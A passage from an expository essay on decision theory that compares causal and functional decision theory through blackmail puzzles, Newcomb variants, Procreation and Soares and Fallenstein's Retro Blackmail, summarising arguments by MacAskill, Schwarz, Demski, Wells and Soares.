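MacAskill uses the case to defend a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which a decision-maker who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act that gives her the most utility. Mechanical blackmail also meets this condition, because nobody can stop the program. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore pay in both cases and reject the fifth premise. He argues that a similar principle for near-certainty would work as well, in reply to the objection that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of anything.

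Demski replied that FDT would accept the principle only for someone who had also been certain beforehand. He compares the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who made a sensible bet, at a trillion trillion to one in his favor, and lost. But the gambler can't recover his stake by changing his mind, while the agent in Bomb can still take the other box. The agent is more like a gambler who has lost and could slip out without paying, in a casino that admits only people it expects to settle their debts. Fiona, who follows FDT, would pay the debt and Carl would slip out, so the comparison doesn't bring the two sides any closer.

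Demski also thinks that a decision problem should specify a definite procedure by which agents come to face it, and that theories should be judged by how well agents do under that procedure. In Bomb, someone who would take the left-hand box almost never faces a bomb. MacAskill objected that judging choices by what one believed beforehand makes learning pointless. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then found she prefers hummus, would have to eat avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by her earlier beliefs is to eat whichever she turns out to like. Following the best policy differs from ordinary learning only in special cases, such as when someone has forecast how she would respond to what she sees.

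Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left-hand box, the predictor never modelled the agent's response to a bomb. So if the real agent sees a bomb, the predictor must have made a mistake, and his response to the bomb can't have influenced her. UDT therefore recommends paying the $100.

If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether he is the simulation. Suppose he cares only about himself, whichever of the two he is. A simulation has nothing to lose, since it ends as soon as it has chosen, but a real person who took the left-hand box would burn. He should therefore take the right-hand box. UDT can't give this answer, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thought that human beings plausibly do have such selfish values. Someone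 answered that even a selfish person would want to bind himself to the left-hand box before opening his eyes. The commenter agreed, but said the person could reply that he hadn't bound himself. A blackmail target who cares only about the person now holding the letter can give the same reply.

### Who does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT largely on the grounds that its agents get more of what they want. Whether they do depends on which agents one compares, for example when the threatener in mechanical blackmail wrongly threatens one refuser in two thousand.

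| Agents compared | CDT agents, who pay | FDT agents, who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the threatener considers | lose $1,000 on average | lose $500 on average |
| Only those holding a letter | lose $1,000 | lose $1,000,000 |

One of Schwarz's readers argued for the comparison in the first row, because situations where FDT does worse are rarer than those where it does better. Schwarz granted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how they came about, though he admits he can't prove it.

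The comparison across everyone is useful to an engineer who wants to build an agent that will do well over its lifetime. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to ask which agent would do best, but that the answer depends on the world the agent will live in. If someone had set out to punish FDT agents and reward CDT agents, the engineer would be unwise to build an FDT agent. MacAskill makes a similar reply to the claim that any parent would be glad to hear that their daughter had adopted FDT. A parent who knows what is in the boxes, when the daughter doesn't, should hope that she follows CDT and takes both. By the same reasoning, a parent who knows that the blackmail letter has already arrived should hope that she pays.

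Wells argues in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that an agent can be richer because of better opportunities rather than better decisions, so the poorer agent could be the more rational one. In a problem he calls Bluecomb, an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and nearly always gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer only because of his eyes, and he leaves $1,000 behind every time. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for a similar reason. If the predictor works from a brain scan, she favors people with some neural property that one-boxers tend to have.

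Wells does think that wealth can be a sign of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. In his Coin Toss problem, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and agents can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Both groups face the same odds, so the coin doesn't explain why those who take the box for free gain $1,000 a month on average while those who buy it lose $2,000.

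Blackmail doesn't meet this condition, because blackmailers mostly leave refusers alone and target payers. A blackmailer who gave both the same opportunities would threaten refusers as often as payers, and paying would then be the better policy. But Fiona would pay this blackmailer too. Equalising the opportunities removes the feature the theories differ on, so it can't show which of them handles blackmail better.

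Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad theory. They imagine a predictor who rewards only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. Her rewards would be no reason to adopt "alphabetical decision theory". They deny that Newcomb's predictor is like this, because she responds only to what she expects the agent to choose, however he arrives at it. Anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever theory he follows. Similarly, a target can decide to refuse, unlike Green, who can't decide to have blue eyes. In the exchange published by MIRI, Soares adds that if it is unfair to criticize CDT for its choices in these problems, it is hard to see how one could criticize any agent for any choice, since an agent can always plead that it is at the mercy of its decision theory.

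Wells could answer that a target can't now change whether the threatener expected her to refuse. He counts anything that doesn't causally depend on an agent's present act as part of her circumstances, and he holds that she has no control over her circumstances. FDT's defenders reject that account of control. Wells faults one version of the argument for one-boxing because its premise about expected returns already assumes EDT. His own argument has a similar weakness against FDT, since it assumes that control is causal.

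*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) avoids some of this by treating an agent's theory as a cause. It compares how much agents would win on average in Newcomb's problem if one could set their decision theory, which may in turn affect the prediction. If the theory wholly determines the prediction, an EDT agent wins $999,000 more than a CDT agent with the usual sums. If the theory has no effect on the prediction, the CDT agent wins $1,000 more. EDT agents win more on average if switching an agent from CDT to EDT lowers the probability that the predictor expects two boxes by more than 0.1 percentage points.

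The same method works for blackmail. A theory that recommends refusing does better than one that recommends paying when r × D is smaller than q × c, where r and q are now the rates of threats that would follow from giving someone the first theory and the second, respectively. This comparison doesn't require imagining a mathematical impossibility, and Carl can accept all of it. He will say that it tells him which theory to install in an agent who has not yet received a letter.

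### Fair problems and Procreation

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best only in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the problem at hand. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, and blackmail isn't fair either, because the outcome also depends on whether the letter has come. FDT does best only if "depends" has a special meaning, which Schwarz considers tailored to FDT. MacAskill calls it a weak argument to say that FDT does best in a class of problems without being able to define the class or explain why it is interesting.

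Demski agreed that the founding paper "dropped the ball" here. His single-player games make the claim precise. These games can't represent a predictor who rewards a theory for its name, so they are all fair problems. UDT by definition gets the highest average payoff in them, judged from the start of the game. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* similarly assumes that if two theories would have every agent perform the same act, the predictor is equally likely to expect two boxes under either. This assumption rules out the alphabet predictor without mentioning FDT, which partly answers Schwarz. But both proposals still measure success from before the letter arrived, which is what Carl objects to.

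In Schwarz's Procreation case, FDT recommends that a man have children, even though this will make him miserable, because his father probably followed FDT too. This case is harder to dismiss as unfair than the alphabet predictor, because nobody in it punishes anyone for following FDT.

A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the case is inconsistent. If every father in the line followed FDT and had children only because his own existence depended on it, the first ancestor, who had no such reason, would have remained childless, and none of his descendants would exist. Schwarz replied that he had assumed only that the father's choice would probably match the son's. He added that he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

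Procreation is a harder case for FDT than blackmail because the two cases differ in who counts toward the average. FDT can count refusers who never receive a letter among its successes, since they are real people who keep their money. But if FDT recommended against having children, the people who lost by it would never have been born. Among those alive to make the choice, followers of CDT are happier. FDT's defenders can still reply that the man in the story would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT gives him what he prefers, though Schwarz would say that his existence is no longer at stake.

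### Changing oneself in time

Before any blackmail happens, Carl would gladly bind himself to refuse. Soares says in the MIRI exchange that every CDT agent should agree to commit now to behaving like an FDT agent in all problems that begin in its future. By his own standards, Carl would do better still if he could convince threateners that he would refuse, then pay if a letter came anyway, but this works only if they can't tell he is pretending. One of Schwarz's readers suggested that in these puzzles people gain by seeming irrational, not by being irrational. Schwarz replied that being irrational, and always having been so, would also help, since the predictor would then very likely have put a million in the box.

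As Soares and Fallenstein pointed out, a CDT agent that rewrites its own code protects itself only against threateners who study it after the rewrite. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* makes the more general point that the policy CDT recommends in advance depends on which earlier moment one chooses and on how the predictor makes her prediction.

Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail exploits this gap. An AI researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent. As in Counterfactual Blackmail, the cautious researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. This time the agent knows the situation, and before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, it can rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher knows the agent can do this and must work out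 from the original code whether it will.

The researcher in effect reasons about a copy of the agent. A CDT agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, so it faces these results:

| | The copy would accept the rewrite | The copy would decline it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts the rewrite | no virus, no loss | virus, agent refuses and loses $150 million |
| Agent declines the rewrite | no virus, no loss | virus, agent pays and loses $100 million |

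The rewrite makes no difference in the first column and costs the agent $50 million in the second, so the agent declines it. The copy declines by the same reasoning, and the researcher releases the virus and collects $100 million. The agent would even pay to avoid the rewrite. If it assigns probability s to the copy declining, avoiding the rewrite is worth s × $50 million to it. Soares and Fallenstein note that s can consistently be 1, in which case the agent would pay $49 million. It would then lose $149 million in total, which it considers better than losing $150 million.

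Fiona considers only the outcomes where she and the copy make the same choice. If both accept, she loses nothing, and if both decline, she loses $100 million, so she accepts. The researcher foresees this and doesn't release the virus.

Considering the rewrite earlier wouldn't help the CDT agent. Even on its first day, its original code would already exist, and it would see no way to influence predictions based on that code. Choosing a policy before any letter arrives is enough to make a CDT agent refuse in Counterfactual Blackmail, but Soares and Fallenstein say that an updateless version of CDT still pays in Retro Blackmail. To refuse there, an agent must treat the copy's choice as depending on its own, and FDT's account of that dependence is the least finished part of the theory.

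The puzzle also requires the researcher to rely on the agent's old code. If the agent could show the researcher its rewritten code before the virus went out, the rewrite would cause the researcher not to release the virus, so CDT would recommend rewriting. A researcher who wanted the money would therefore have reason not to look at the new code.

People have no source code to steal, but a threatener may have known her target for years before he resolved never to pay. Suppose Carl follows CDT and can bind himself at forty to a policy on blackmail. He will bind himself to refuse a stranger who starts investigating him at forty-one, but to pay an old friend who relies on what she learnt about him at thirty, because his choice at forty can't change what she learnt. Fiona, who follows FDT, refuses the friend as well, if what the friend learnt still reflects how Fiona decides.

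### A taste for revenge

Schwarz suggests that we could also design agents who refuse blackmail by keeping CDT and changing what the agents want. If Donald is so proud that he would rather take Stormy down with him than submit, refusing has the best effects by his own values, and Stormy has no reason to blackmail him. Schwarz notes that CDT agents "with a vengeful streak", like FDT agents, rarely face blackmail. He thinks evolution could have made people refuse blackmail without making them follow FDT.

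One can work out how vengeful the agent has to be. Suppose the target counts each dollar the threatener loses as worth v dollars of his own, and minds each dollar she gains to the same degree. Paying is then worth −c − vc to him, and refusing is worth −D + vk, where k is what carrying out the threat costs her. He refuses when

v > (D − c) / (k + c)

| Case | Harm (D) | Demand (c) | Threatener's loss (k) | v must exceed |
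|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $150 million | $100 million | $150 million | 0.2 |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | about 1 |
| Schwarz's $1 demand, if exposure costs the blackmailer $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1 | $10,000 | about 100 |

In Counterfactual Blackmail, a mild grudge is enough to make the target refuse. In mechanical blackmail, he has to want the threatener to lose money almost as much as he wants to keep his own. To refuse the $1 demand, he must be willing to give up nearly $100 for every dollar she loses.

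The agent's desire for revenge has drawbacks. If a threatener writes to him by mistake, he refuses and loses $1,000,000, as Fiona does, though he gets the revenge he wanted. He also refuses when refusing can't have deterred anyone. Fiona pays a blackmailer who writes to everyone, but the vengeful agent refuses if he hates the blackmailer enough. A threatener who wants him to suffer can provoke him into refusing. And if his dislike extends beyond people who threaten him, he will spend money to ruin rivals.

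A desire for revenge doesn't replace FDT outside blackmail. It gives an agent no reason to pay the driver who rescued him from the desert. He would need some other preference to do that, such as a dislike of cheating people. To cooperate with a clone in a prisoner's dilemma, he would have to care about the clone's sentence as much as his own. Schwarz would build an agent that cares what happens to others. He accepts that it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

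Someone who has been proud since childhood can deter a threatener who has known him all his life. But a selfish CDT agent choosing whether to become vengeful is in the same position as the agent in Retro Blackmail. If the threatener formed her opinion of him before he chooses, he won't become vengeful, because he thinks vengefulness can only make him refuse a threat that is coming anyway.

### Judging acts and judging agents

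Academic philosophers have mostly not accepted FDT. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. Soares and Levinstein later published the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, claiming that the best action can be causally dominated, meaning that another action does better however the rest of the world is arranged. Even so, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an online critique, jokes that FDT has no academic adherents. A commenter replied that many of the most accomplished philosophers now work partly outside universities and that a good share of them accept some form of FDT. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that the theory applies most clearly to fantastic scenarios in which a predictor simulates the agent's thoughts. It says that asking an agent to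 imagine previous participants choosing differently too is "rather extravagant."

The two sides may be answering different questions. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, from a decision procedure, a method for choosing. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out early. He suggests that CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly looking for the best procedure, which would make it odd to compare the theories as rivals. He also doubts that FDT would be the best procedure, since no human brain could do the calculations at every moment, and he is glad he relies on rough rules instead.

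MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, which applies causal reasoning to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. Under global CDT, paying a blackmailer can be the right act even though a refuser is the right sort of person to be. A refuser who gets a letter by mistake therefore acts wrongly when he refuses, and he does so because of a character that is right to have. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) takes a related view and attributes the long disagreement to the two camps having different projects. It quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the dispute is about how to use words such as "right". The 2026 critique insists that decision theory is only about which decisions are sensible, and a commenter objected that this tries to win the argument by definition.

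The disagreement is more than verbal, because the target still has to decide whether to send the money. Demski argues that carefully distinguishing the levels doesn't remove the conflict between them. On his view, the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should prescribe the best actions. CDT doesn't meet this standard, since it often fails to recommend itself.

In the MIRI exchange, Soares's correspondent suggested as a compromise that FDT is the best algorithm to have beforehand, but that someone who cares about his own life from now on should do whatever is best for him given what he has learnt. Soares answered that he can simply act as he would have committed to act, and compared this to keeping a New Year's resolution. A dieter would like to eat cake today and leave the dieting to his future selves, but they reason much as he does, so if he gives in today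 they probably will too. The comparison is weaker for the blackmail victim in Schwarz's case, who will face no future blackmailers and whose refusal will not influence any later decision.

Soares concedes that no argument could persuade a true CDT agent to use another theory in problems that began in its past, because CDT is internally consistent. He thinks humans are not true CDT agents and can give up the theory if they find its results bad enough. They then have to compare two unattractive results. Carl loses $100 million to a researcher with an old copy of his code, and Fiona accepts ruin when she could have avoided it for a dollar.
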